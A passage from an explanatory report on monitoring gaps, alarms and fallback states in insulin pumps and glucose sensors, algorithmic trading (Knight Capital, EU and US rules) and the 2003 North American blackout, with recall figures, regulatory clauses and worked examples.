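The capture rate also leaves out sensors that have stopped, because each day's figure covers only sensors that provided data that day. Of 131 sensors, 25 shut themselves off early after their self-diagnostics detected a problem. The FDA estimates that 73.9% last the full 15 days. A sensor that shuts off overnight could leave the pump without data until the wearer wakes and replaces it.

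The new sensor then needs 60 minutes to warm up, during which the wearer has to rely on a fingerstick meter. The FDA therefore cleared a product with a one-hour gap in its data at every sensor change. This gap is easier to justify than an hour's dropout at a random time, because the wearer usually chooses when it happens. The sensor has a 12-hour grace period at the end of its life so that the wearer can change it at a convenient time.

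### What the pump does when readings stop

When automation is off, a Tandem pump can fall back on a simpler mode. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) says that in this mode the pump follows a profile the user has programmed and makes no automatic adjustments. Wearers still get their background insulin, but the pump no longer responds to their glucose.

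This fallback has its own risk, because it may undo what the algorithm was doing. Suppose the algorithm has suspended insulin because the wearer's glucose is low, and the readings then stop. If the profile rate is 0.8 units an hour and each unit lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL (invented figures), an hour on the profile would eventually leave it 40 mg/dL lower than if the suspension had continued.

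If the pump instead stopped all insulin for six hours, it would withhold 4.8 units, and by the same arithmetic glucose would end up 240 mg/dL higher than on the profile. Real bodies respond less predictably than this calculation assumes. A short pause can protect someone whose glucose is already low, but a long one endangers anyone who depends on the pump. The better fallback therefore depends on the last readings and on how long sensor data has been missing.

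A gap can also cause dosing errors after readings resume. The FDA's record describes a defect in version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software, which estimated glucose trends wrongly if the reading at the start or end of a gap was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin, even if the sensor had reconnected and was sending accurate readings. Tandem told users to turn the automation off immediately and keep using the pump on its programmed profile. The record covers only 85 Mobi pumps, but the defect shows that tests of gap handling have to include the return of data.

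### Why stopping insulin is not a safe fallback

Several Tandem recalls show what happens when an insulin pump responds to a fault by stopping.

The largest concerns an alarm for blockages in the insulin supply. Some Tandem Mobi pumps detected blockages that didn't exist and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America (2026), which relayed an FDA notice. Suspending delivery does little harm when the tube is blocked, because insulin isn't getting through anyway, but after a false alarm it causes the shortage the alarm is meant to warn about, and a wearer who sleeps through the alarm gets no insulin until morning.

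In two other cases, the fault lay in the parts that alert the user. Faulty speaker wiring in the t:slim X2 pump could cause a malfunction that stopped insulin delivery, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*. HCAM's *FDA Alert*, a notice for care homes, adds that users could also lose their live glucose readings, and reports 59 injuries and no deaths. This was a common-cause failure because one fault could both stop the insulin and remove the readings that would have shown the effect.

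The Mobi's software monitors the current flowing through the pump's vibration motor, which is used for alerts. The FDA reports that this check could falsely detect a motor failure. MedTech Dive reports that the malfunction stopped insulin delivery, and that Tandem had linked four serious injuries to it by 4 November 2025.

If a pump's buzzer breaks, continuing at the programmed rate and showing a warning some other way could well be safer than stopping. A pump that can't raise an alarm might overdose someone without warning, which is a reason to stop it. But stopping will harm a person who depends on the pump unless someone notices.

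A phone app caused a fourth set of stoppages. In 2024, version 2.7 of Tandem's iPhone app kept crashing and restarting, and the FDA found that the resulting radio traffic could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The software caused 224 injuries, according to *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* in Cardiovascular Business. Testing the pump alone would have missed the problem because the fault was in the phone app.

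These totals count injuries that companies reported in connection with each fault. They can't be used to rank the faults by risk because they don't include how many people used the affected pumps. But they show that loss of insulin injures people even when the pump has stopped by design.

Insulin can also stop reaching the body while the pump appears to be working. In 2026, Insulet issued a correction for about 7 million Omnipod pods, small pumps worn on the skin. Some had a tear in the tube that could let insulin leak out unnoticed. The company reported 24 serious adverse events and no deaths. The fault did not affect glucose sensors, so rising readings could still reveal it.

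### The Dexcom Follow outage

Parents often monitor a child's glucose as a second check. Dexcom's Follow service sends the child's readings to the parents' phones and alerts them when glucose is too high or too low. Around midnight on Friday 29 November 2019, the service failed, and thousands of people stopped receiving information they relied on.

O'Connor (2019) describes a ten-year-old boy in Connecticut whose glucose fell to a dangerous level while he slept. His mother's phone received no alert. At about 5 a.m. his six-year-old brother heard him moaning and screamed for help. The parents woke the boy and gave him apple juice and gummy sweets, which brought his glucose back to a safe level.

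The blackout was a silent failure for carers. *Parents of Children With Diabetes Are Furious Following the Blackout* (Mukherjee, 2019) quotes a parent whose son went unattended from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m. without a single "no data" notification. That notification is meant to work as a heartbeat alarm, which sounds when readings stop arriving, but if it has to come from the same servers as the readings, it will fail along with them. A timer on the parent's phone, set to sound after perhaps 20 minutes without a fresh reading, would not depend on the servers.

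Dexcom posted one of its first public notices on Facebook at 8:03 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday, at least eight hours after the failure. The company blamed a server overload that followed a backlog of data. MedTech Dive (2019) reports that service was back to "near normal performance" late on Monday. Mukherjee knew of no devastating health effects by then, though the Connecticut case suggests that this was partly luck.

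The rule on sensor gaps offered little protection against the Dexcom outage, which cut off the sharing of data with carers (Crotti, 2019, *Dexcom CEO apologizes for remote monitoring outage*). A sensor can send its readings straight to a nearby pump or phone, and the FDA's summary for the G7 15 Day states that one of Dexcom's cloud links is not intended for automated insulin delivery. Keeping the dosing loop off the internet is a good design choice, but it doesn't help a parent monitoring from another room when data sharing fails.

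Such a failure would also be hard to detect in a clinical study. A study with 130 participants can measure how often individual sensors lose contact, but not what happens when every customer's data backs up on the same servers. The risk has not gone away. IsDown (2026), a site that tracks service outages, lists an interruption to Follow's push notifications on 9 March 2026.

### Missing readings and wrong readings

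A pump can detect a missing reading, but a wrong one arrives on time and looks like any other, so a sensor with a capture rate of 100% can still be dangerous. The FDA's rule lists missing and wrong readings as separate risks, and it addresses wrong readings through its accuracy requirements rather than its ban on gaps.

The deadliest of these recalls involved Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, some of which gave falsely low glucose readings. People who believed the readings might eat more carbohydrate than they needed, or skip or delay their insulin. By 14 November 2025, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to an FDA alert. By 7 January 2026, the number of injuries had risen to 860 and the number of deaths was unchanged, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. HealthDay reports that about 3 million sensors were affected and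 that none of the deaths were in the United States.

An earlier recall, in 2024, concerned Libre 3 sensors that read too high. That error can lead to an insulin overdose and severe low blood sugar, which can kill much faster than underdosing usually does. The FDA counted two injuries and no deaths, but the falsely low readings caused far more reported harm. The FDA warns specifically of wrong readings that go undetected "over an extended period", and wearers have little reason to check an uninterrupted stream of plausible numbers.

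Checks against wrong readings can create gaps. When a sensor's self-diagnostics shut it off, a possibly false reading becomes a missing one, so a maker could improve the sensor's capture rate by letting more doubtful readings through. A filing for the Dexcom G6, summarised in the Innolitics database of device records, describes an algorithm update meant to improve data availability by changing how noisy signals are handled, and to better detect sensors near the end of their life. Such a change may well be sound, but a regulator has to look at accuracy and availability together to tell whether it is.

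The remaining safeguard is a second measurement. The FDA tells Libre users to check with a blood glucose meter when the readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. This works for someone who is awake and feels unwell, but a sleeping user can't do it, and a pump with only one sensor has no second reading to compare.

### False alarms and alarm fatigue

A stricter alarm catches more problems but wakes people more often. After too many alarms that need no action, people tend to ignore or silence them, which is called alarm fatigue. It also limits night-time alerts at AI laboratories. The FDA's summary for the G7 15 Day shows how the alerts performed at different settings. An alert counted as false if blood glucose did not fall below the setting within 15 minutes before or after the alert. The false-alert numbers below are calculated from the published percentages.

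| Low alert set at | Alerts in the study | False alerts | Share false | Low events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mg/dL | 1,211 | 642 | 53.0% | 17.4% |
| 70 mg/dL | 4,978 | 881 | 17.7% | 7.9% |
| 90 mg/dL | 11,268 | 1,059 | 9.4% | 2.9% |

At the lowest setting, more than half the alerts were false, and the system still missed about one event in six. Raising the setting lowers both rates but makes the alarm go off far more often. The share of false alerts is therefore a poor guide to how tiring an alarm is. Most of the extra alerts count as true, but a person at 88 mg/dL is in no immediate danger and might reasonably resent being woken.

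A false alert at 55 may still be useful. When the sensor read between 40 and 60, the laboratory value was 80 or lower in 96% of cases, so the person was usually low or close to it. An alert at 65 gives someone whose glucose is falling time to eat.

At the 55 mg/dL alert level, the older Dexcom G6 had fewer false alerts than the newer sensor but missed about twice the share of events. According to the FDA's 2018 summary, reproduced by Innolitics, 33.4% of the G6's alerts were false, and it missed 36.1% of events. The two studies involved different people, so the comparison is only rough.

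Whether a stricter setting helps depends on how people respond to it. Suppose a parent gets up for 95% of alerts at the 55 setting. The system catches 82.6% of those lows, so the parent responds to about 78% of them. Even if a higher setting caught every one of them, the parent would have to get up for at least 78% of a much larger number of alerts to do as well. A higher setting gives more warning, so a slower response may still be in time, but that doesn't help if the parent has turned the alarm off.

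## Trading software: Knight Capital and the five-second alert rule

A parent woken by a glucose alarm usually has minutes to act, but faulty trading software can complete thousands of unwanted trades before anyone finishes reading an alert.

For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, traded shares that no customer had asked for. The trades cost the firm more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

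### How retired code came back into use

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' "parent" orders and sent them to exchanges as smaller "child" orders. It had a function called Power Peg, in which a counter stopped the child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop.

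In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its engineers wrote new code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker) that had once switched it on. They installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server, the flag still activated Power Peg.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending orders after the original ones had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. The faulty code turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 each. Knight was left holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

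### What the staff could have known

| Time | What happened | What information existed | Who had to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter | A test could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped | Nobody: no written procedure required a test |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed the eighth server | A second check could have shown it | Nobody: Knight required no second check |
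| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 | SMARS processed pre-market orders | 97 automatic e-mails gave the error "Power Peg disabled" | Nobody: staff generally did not read such messages |
| 9:30 | The unwanted trading began | Senior staff saw large positions building up | Whoever was watching, without automatic alerts |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Technicians looked for the fault | The positions kept growing | The technology team, without guidance on when to disconnect |

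The e-mails started 89 minutes before the market opened. They named a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier, so an engineer who read one would have had good reason to inspect the servers. Nobody acted on these alerts, which is one of the five kinds of gap.

After 9:30, the unwanted trades collected in an account with a position limit of $2 million. Knight's monitoring program didn't display that limit, raise alerts or block orders. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. The same trades that caused the losses also degraded the monitor, which made this a common-cause failure.

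The technicians searched for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too. The SEC gives no separate time for the decision to stop, so the 45 minutes cover diagnosis, decision and disconnection.

Knight's staff had a reason to hesitate, since SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares and disconnecting it would have let customers down. Suppose that disconnecting would have cost $1 million (an invented figure). The actual loss averaged about $170,000 a second over 45 minutes. Even if the staff had seen only a 10% chance of a fault this bad, the expected loss from waiting would have been $17,000 a second, which after a minute is more than the cost of disconnecting. Nobody at Knight knew the rate of loss that morning, but a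 firm can do this kind of calculation in advance and turn the result into a standing instruction.

### The European rule, clause by clause

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 16 covers real-time monitoring.

The first requires a firm to monitor in real time whenever it is sending orders to trading venues, and to cover all algorithmic trading under its code, including its clients'. The duty thus applies only while the software can do harm. A firm that sends orders before the main session must start monitoring then, so a similar rule would probably have required monitoring at Knight well before 9:30.

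The second paragraph requires monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and either the risk management function or an independent risk control function. An outside company can fill the independent role if it does not answer to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. The paragraph doesn't require the two parties to use separate data, so one faulty display could mislead both.

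The third requires the monitoring staff to respond "in a timely manner" and to start remedial action where necessary. The fourth requires that regulators and trading venues be able to reach those staff at all times. Firms must periodically test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

The fifth requires the monitoring system to generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The system must also alert staff when an algorithm triggers a venue's circuit breaker, which halts trading. The firm then needs a process for acting as soon as possible, which may mean an orderly withdrawal from the market.

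The five-second rule therefore limits only the time until an alert. The inequality for the tolerable gap also includes the time to decide and the time to act, and Article 16 sets no numerical limit on either. Under the regulation's preamble, alerts should come as fast as technically possible, but firms may consider reasonable efficiency and expense when they respond.

The deadline also depends on what counts as the relevant event. If one firm sets its alert at a loss of $1 million and another at $10 million, the second firm's five seconds start later, even though both firms comply.

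Under the FCA Handbook's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, a British version of the venue rule, trading venues must also monitor their members' orders in real time and generate alerts within five seconds. A venue can therefore notice a runaway algorithm even if the firm's own monitor has failed, though it sees only the orders that reach it.

### How much can happen in five seconds

The SEC says that SMARS sent "millions" of child orders but gives no count, so completed trades are the best available measure, although one order can produce several trades or none. Four million trades in 45 minutes is about 1,480 a second, or 7,400 in five seconds. In an average five seconds, Knight traded about 735,000 shares, added $12.3 million to its unwanted positions and lost about $850,000. The rate probably rose after the technicians spread the fault to the other servers.

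Financial loss has no single point where harm becomes irreversible, so a firm has to choose how much it is willing to lose. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. At its average rate of loss on 1 August 2012, it would have lost that much in 44 seconds. An alert after five seconds would have left 39 seconds to decide and disconnect, which is feasible only for someone with clear instructions and the authority to act.

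Raising the alert after a minute instead of five seconds would have added about $9.4 million to the loss, only 2% of the total. The five-second deadline therefore does little to limit losses unless the firm can also decide quickly. Most of Knight's loss came from the long delay after senior staff had seen the positions.

### Kill functions and automatic shutdown

Article 12 of the regulation requires a "kill functionality". In an emergency, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at any or all venues. It must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

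Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, and an algorithm that is still running can send new orders. The regulation therefore also requires firms to be able to shut down their algorithms without disrupting the market. Even a clean shutdown would have left Knight with the positions it had already built up, and their value could have kept changing. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for trading software, but an earlier stop leaves a smaller position to unwind.

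Article 15 also requires the system to shut down automatically after it has repeated a strategy a preset number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Like the automatic trip at the chemical reactor, this shutdown avoids the delay of waiting for a person to decide.

### The American rule: checks before an order leaves

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, relies more on preventing bad orders than on monitoring. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) required brokers to have controls that systematically limit their financial exposure. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), these controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would take the broker or a customer over preset credit or capital thresholds, that have the wrong price or size, or that appear to be duplicates.

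The rule requires some monitoring, since surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, but it sets no deadline for an alert. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

This rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that March, but because of a drafting error, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

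### Whether limits make the deadline less important

There is a good argument that firms with strong pre-trade limits need not worry much about how fast alerts arrive. A pre-trade check examines every order and rejects bad ones before they can do harm, so there is no delay between detecting a problem and acting on it. At the average rate they accumulated, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. A limit that blocked further orders at that point would have acted before a five-second alert was due.

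The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), describes a check that closely fits Knight's failure. When an algorithm splits an order, ESMA expects firms to compare the running total of the child orders with the parent order, partly to prevent loops. A working check of this kind would have stopped Power Peg as soon as each of the 212 orders was complete.

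But the argument holds only if the limits exist, are in the right place and work. Knight had several controls against erroneous orders, all of which acted before the orders reached SMARS, and the fault was in SMARS itself. A price cap did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened.

Limits also hide a fault if nobody looks at what they reject. Knight's 97 e-mails were reject messages, and the fault that caused them was still there when the market opened. ESMA recommends "soft blocks", lower limits that warn the trader before an order reaches the hard limit, and says that repeated warnings should alert the monitoring staff.

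Trading limits and monitoring both failed at Citigroup's London trading firm in May 2022. A trader entered a far larger basket of share sales than intended, and an algorithm began selling it in portions scheduled over the rest of the day. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the firm had no hard block to reject the whole basket. The trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without scrolling through all its alerts, and the real-time monitoring was too slow to escalate internal alerts. FX News Group's *FCA fines Citigroup Global Markets Limited £27.7M* reports that the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

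A hard block would have been better protection for Citigroup too. Without one, faster monitoring could have reduced the damage, because most of the selling was still to come. Limits are the only practical defence against harm within the first few seconds. Monitoring is for losses that build up more slowly below the limits, and for cases where a limit is missing or overridden. Some deadline is therefore still needed, but the case for exactly five seconds is weaker.

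British regulators fined the London firm a total of £61.6 million, according to Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*. The German regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German firm €12,975,000. Markets Media (2024) reports that BaFin held the German firm responsible even though it had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London.

### Findings and fines in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade on their own account and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. At some, however, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand well how they worked. The review relied on the firms' self-assessments, a data request and meetings, which provide weaker evidence than a test with an artificial fault. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading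 controls* (2025) discloses that the regulator required formal attestations from two of the firms to ensure they made progress.

ESMA reached a less favourable conclusion about the EU as a whole. Most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust". In its briefing, ESMA does not count a block as a hard block if a trader can override it. Neither regulator's publication creates new requirements, so the five-second deadline still applies.

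In March 2026, the FCA fined Dinosaur Merchant Bank £338,000 over a different kind of monitoring, the search for insider dealing and market manipulation. The European regulation allows alerts from this monitoring to arrive the next trading day. According to Financial Institutions News' *FCA fines investment firm over market abuse controls failure* (2026), the bank introduced a new order system in June 2024, and none of the roughly $3.05 billion in trades that went through it by October reached the automatic surveillance system.

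The failure was silent because a surveillance system that receives no trades from a platform raises no alerts about it. Investment Executive reports that when reviewers later ran the checks on the missing trades, the checks produced 2,916 alerts, though an alert is only a reason to investigate. Comparing the number of trades executed each day with the number the surveillance system received would have revealed the gap within a day. The bank found the problem in October 2024 but did not properly fix it until May 2025.

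## The power grid: the 2003 blackout and the duty to monitor the monitor

A stalled alarm program in a power-grid control room raises no alerts, just like surveillance software that receives no trades. On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, worked with a stalled alarm program for almost an hour and a half while their main lines failed. Shortly after 4 p.m., the failures spread beyond Ohio. The blackout covered an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and some places had no power for four days.

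The fullest account is the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, a government inquiry. The report reconstructs the afternoon from computer records, interviews and recorded phone calls. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

### How a control room sees the grid

Operators know the state of a grid only from its instruments. Devices at power stations and substations measure voltages, power flows and the positions of switches, and a telemetry system called SCADA collects the readings at intervals of a few seconds to several minutes. An alarm processor checks them against set limits and alerts the operators, by sound or on screen, when something changes. The readings cover only part of the network, so a program called a state estimator fits them to a mathematical model to calculate the voltages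 and flows everywhere. Contingency analysis then removes one line or generator at a time from the model and checks whether the rest could carry the load.

Operators need this last step because a grid can be in danger while every reading is normal. Suppose three equal lines, each rated at 100 megawatts (MW), bring 210 MW into a city. Each carries 70 MW, and no alarm sounds. If one line fails, the other two must carry 105 MW each, which overloads both. Engineers call a grid "N-1 secure" if it can lose any single element without such an overload. Operators can tell that this grid is not N-1 secure only from the contingency analysis.

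### Two monitors fail on the same afternoon

FirstEnergy ran its own lines. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the regional reliability coordinator, was supposed to spot trouble developing across several companies' networks.

MISO's state estimator failed first. At about 12:15 it produced a result with too large an error, because its model still showed an out-of-service line as in service. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the model and had good results by 13:07. He forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again, because a line in southern Ohio had tripped (disconnected automatically) at 14:02 and the model didn't show that. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that line as the cause. An operator mistakenly told him it was in service, and about 20 minutes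 passed before anyone phoned a neighbouring coordinator to check.

FirstEnergy's alarm processor stalled shortly after 14:14, the time of its last valid alarm. It got stuck on one event, and new data piled up behind it until the program's memory buffers overflowed. At 14:41 the server running it failed, and a backup server took over automatically. The alarm processor was still stalled when it moved to the backup with everything else, so the switch did not restore the alarms, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

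| Time | On the grid | FirstEnergy's alarms | MISO's state estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | Normal | Working | Error too large to use |
| 13:07 | Normal | Working | Good result by hand; automatic runs still off |
| 13:31 | A large generator near Cleveland shuts down | Working | Off |
| 14:02 | A line in southern Ohio trips | Working | Off |
| 14:14 | Voltages already falling | Stall after the last valid alarm | Off |
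| 14:54 | | Both servers down | Running, but no valid result |
| 15:05 | First main FirstEnergy line trips | Stalled | No valid result |
| 15:32 | Second main line trips | Stalled | No valid result |
| 15:41 | Third main line trips for good | Stalled | Solved; contingency analysis run by hand |
| 16:04 | Smaller lines failing around Akron | Stalled | Fully automatic again |
| 16:06 | Sammis-Star line trips; cascade begins | Stalled | Working |

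The two gaps overlapped for 87 minutes, from 14:14 to 15:41, and FirstEnergy's first three main lines failed in that time. The overlap was partly bad luck, since the two faults were unrelated, but both lasted so long because nobody noticed them. If MISO's trigger had been on, the estimator would probably have failed visibly within five minutes of the 14:02 trip, about half an hour before anyone at MISO began to investigate.

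### Why the operators trusted the silence

The rest of FirstEnergy's system generally kept collecting valid data and sending it to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company. The data was also available in FirstEnergy's own control room, but nobody had a reason to open the screens that showed it. As the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explains, operators who know that their alarms have failed can check the screens by hand. This work is slow and tiring, and nobody does it when everything seems fine.

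Calls from AEP should have revealed the problem. One of the main lines briefly tripped and reconnected at 14:27, and AEP phoned five minutes later to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm, so they did not pursue it. When AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment on site, they gave the same answer. The operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that AEP was wrong, which is reasonable only if the alarms work.

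Automatic pages told FirstEnergy's computer staff, but not the operators, that servers had failed. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem, because diagnostics showed every program running. They didn't ask the control room whether alarms were coming in. A control-room operator first told them that the alarms weren't working at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. They decided against a full system restart, which might have fixed the fault but would have left the operators with even less information at a critical moment. FirstEnergy restarted the system early the next morning, and the alarms came back.

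Even the paper charts on the control-room wall were misleading. While the servers were down, most of the pens kept drawing the last value received. Anyone might have recognised the resulting flat lines as impossible, but the Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed.

One way to detect such a failure is to track the time since the last alarm. Suppose alarms on a busy summer afternoon arrive at random, once every two minutes on average (an invented rate). The chance of 15 minutes without one is e^(−7.5), or about 1 in 1,800. A timer set to 15 minutes could have alerted FirstEnergy's operators at 14:29, more than half an hour before the first main line failed. At night, if alarms averaged one every half hour, a 15-minute gap would occur 61% of the time and the timer would be useless. A test alarm sent through the whole system every minute works at any hour.

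### The trees

The three main lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings when each touched an overgrown tree and failed. No alarm processor would have measured the distance between the wires and the trees. FirstEnergy flew over its lines twice a year to look for overgrown trees, but the Task Force concluded that such flights don't reliably show how close a tree is to the wire. A crew was trimming trees three spans away when the second line made contact. The crew's report reached the control room at 15:45 but named the wrong line, one on which the operators could still see power flowing.

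Working alarms would not have prevented the first line from tripping. But with them, FirstEnergy would have known at 15:05 that it had lost a line and might no longer be able to withstand the loss of another.

### What an earlier warning could have achieved

By about 15:46, the only remedy left was to cut off customers (load shedding) in and around Cleveland and Akron. The Task Force estimates that FirstEnergy would have had to drop at least 1,500 MW, about 12% of its load that afternoon, whereas the blackout interrupted 61,800 MW.

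If we count only megawatts, shedding 1,500 to avoid a possible loss of 61,800 is worthwhile when the chance of a full blackout is above 2.4%. The true threshold was lower, because a controlled cut can be much shorter than a collapse. But nobody in the control room knew how large the blackout would be, and an operator who believes the grid is sound will not cut power to several suburbs because of a puzzling phone call.

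The report isn't entirely consistent about the deadline for load shedding. According to one passage, by 15:46 it may already have been too late to make a difference. According to another, shedding 1,500 MW at any time before the Sammis-Star line tripped at 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. The time to harm, counted from the first main line's failure at 15:05:41, was therefore roughly 40 to 60 minutes.

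FirstEnergy would have needed much of that time to act. It had no automatic load shedding and could disconnect few customers by remote control. The less disruptive option, rescheduling power sales between companies, normally takes effect 30 to 60 minutes after the order. AEP asked for this at 15:35 to relieve the third line, which failed while the two parties were still discussing the request. The investigators calculated that rescheduling would hardly have helped.

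### The half-hour rule

The Task Force's first demand was for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties, and these are now in place. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces them in the United States.

One of these standards, quoted in NERC's compliance guide *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real-time Assessments*, requires companies that operate transmission lines to ensure that a real-time assessment takes place at least once every 30 minutes. A companion standard, IRO-008, covers regional coordinators such as MISO. The assessment must consider both the grid's present state and its state after a possible failure.

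ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes a real-time assessment as a human judgement on the output of the state estimator and the contingency analysis, so running the software is not enough. In 2003, FirstEnergy already ran a state estimator every 30 minutes. Its contingency model was probably running too, but nobody consulted it on the afternoon of the blackout.

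The drafters took the 30-minute limit from an older rule for coordinators, according to NERC's *Comments Received 2014-03 TOP IRO December 2014* (2014). It also matches the criteria in force in 2003, which gave a company 30 minutes after losing a line to make its grid secure again.

The likely reasoning behind both limits is that an N-1 secure grid survives its first loss, and the second loss required for harm seldom follows quickly. If a region loses a major line or generator once every ten days on average (an invented rate), the chance of another loss within half an hour is about 0.2%. But this calculation treats failures as independent, and in Ohio they weren't. Trees had grown too close to several lines, and each failure pushed more current through the remaining lines, which heated them and made them sag. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, and the third less than ten minutes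 after that.

Suppose the half-hour rule had applied and FirstEnergy had completed an assessment just before 15:05:41. The next would have been due at 15:35:41. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the operators needed 5 minutes to interpret the result, 5 to decide and 15 to disconnect enough customers. With a 25-minute response, the longest tolerable gap between assessments is 15 minutes if the deadline was 15:46 and 35 minutes if it was 16:06. Half-hourly assessments are therefore frequent enough only on the Task Force's more optimistic estimate. MISO's five-minute schedule, had it been running, would have been frequent enough on either.

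The two 30-minute allowances can also follow one another. A company that needed the full half hour to discover the problem and another to correct it would have finished at 16:05:41, 16 seconds before the Sammis-Star line tripped.

Some companies thought the rule too strict. One commenter in NERC's *Comments Received 2014-03 TOP IRO October 2014* (2014) asked for two hours after the loss of the control-room computer system, because companies had two hours to restore their picture of the grid after evacuating a control centre. Another wanted a longer interval, set in a company's operating plan, while the grid was in a known state. That request has some logic, since an old analysis stays valid as long as nothing changes, but a company that has lost its telemetry can't be sure that nothing has changed. TOP-001-3, as adopted, contains neither exception.

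The deadline therefore still applies when the computers fail, so companies need another way to make the assessment. NERC's *Real-time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper* (2021) recommends that they decide in advance when to switch to an alternative method, for example after 10 or 15 minutes, and that they train for it. Switching after 15 minutes leaves staff another 15 to complete the assessment. It also recommends that companies define what they expect from neighbours they call for help. In 2003 the obvious organisation to call would have been MISO, but its own analysis was not working.

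### Once the cascade begins

No assessment schedule helps once a cascade has started. The Task Force defines a cascade as a spreading sequence of line and generator trips, and says that people cannot stop one after it begins. The Sammis-Star line tripped at 16:05:57. Within seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations were off, and most of the damage came in the last three minutes. A half-hourly assessment could miss the entire event, which lasted less than a quarter of the interval between assessments. Harm came so quickly that the tolerable gap for a human operator is negative, meaning that an operator could not respond in time even with continuous monitoring.

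Automatic protection has to take over. Devices called relays measure current and voltage on each line and can disconnect it less than a tenth of a second after detecting a short circuit. On 14 August they were fast enough, but many disconnected lines that had no short circuit. Sammis-Star was only overloaded when its relay measured a high current and a low voltage, as it would for a distant short circuit, and disconnected the line. Other relays with similar settings did the same, and the Task Force found that they made the cascade spread faster and further.

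The relays worked as designed, disconnecting individual lines to protect them from damage. But when a line disconnects, its load moves at once to the remaining lines. Disconnection is therefore a sound fallback state for one line but a poor one when many lines overload in succession. Automatic load shedding protects the grid as a whole by cutting off some customers when frequency or voltage falls too far. Most of New England kept its power that day because it separated from the failing region with enough generation and fast load shedding to restore the balance between supply and demand.

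### Monitoring the alarm processor

The standards also address the 88 minutes of silence. Under NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)*, transmission operators and the organisations that balance supply and demand must have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies control-room operators when the alarm processor fails. *IRO-018-1(i)* extends this duty to regional coordinators.

The notification has to go to the operators themselves. At FirstEnergy, automatic messages about the failed servers went to the computer staff, who didn't pass them on, so a rule that only required alerting someone would have changed little.

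NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) suggests a heartbeat or watchdog and allows the monitor to be part of the same system or separate from it. In either case, a stall of the alarm processor should not also disable the monitor. This addresses FirstEnergy's first failure well. The frozen processor that the staff restarted at 15:08 is harder to detect, because diagnostics reported it as running, and a monitor that checked only whether the program was running would have done the same. To detect this failure, the monitor has to check that abnormal data produces alarms.

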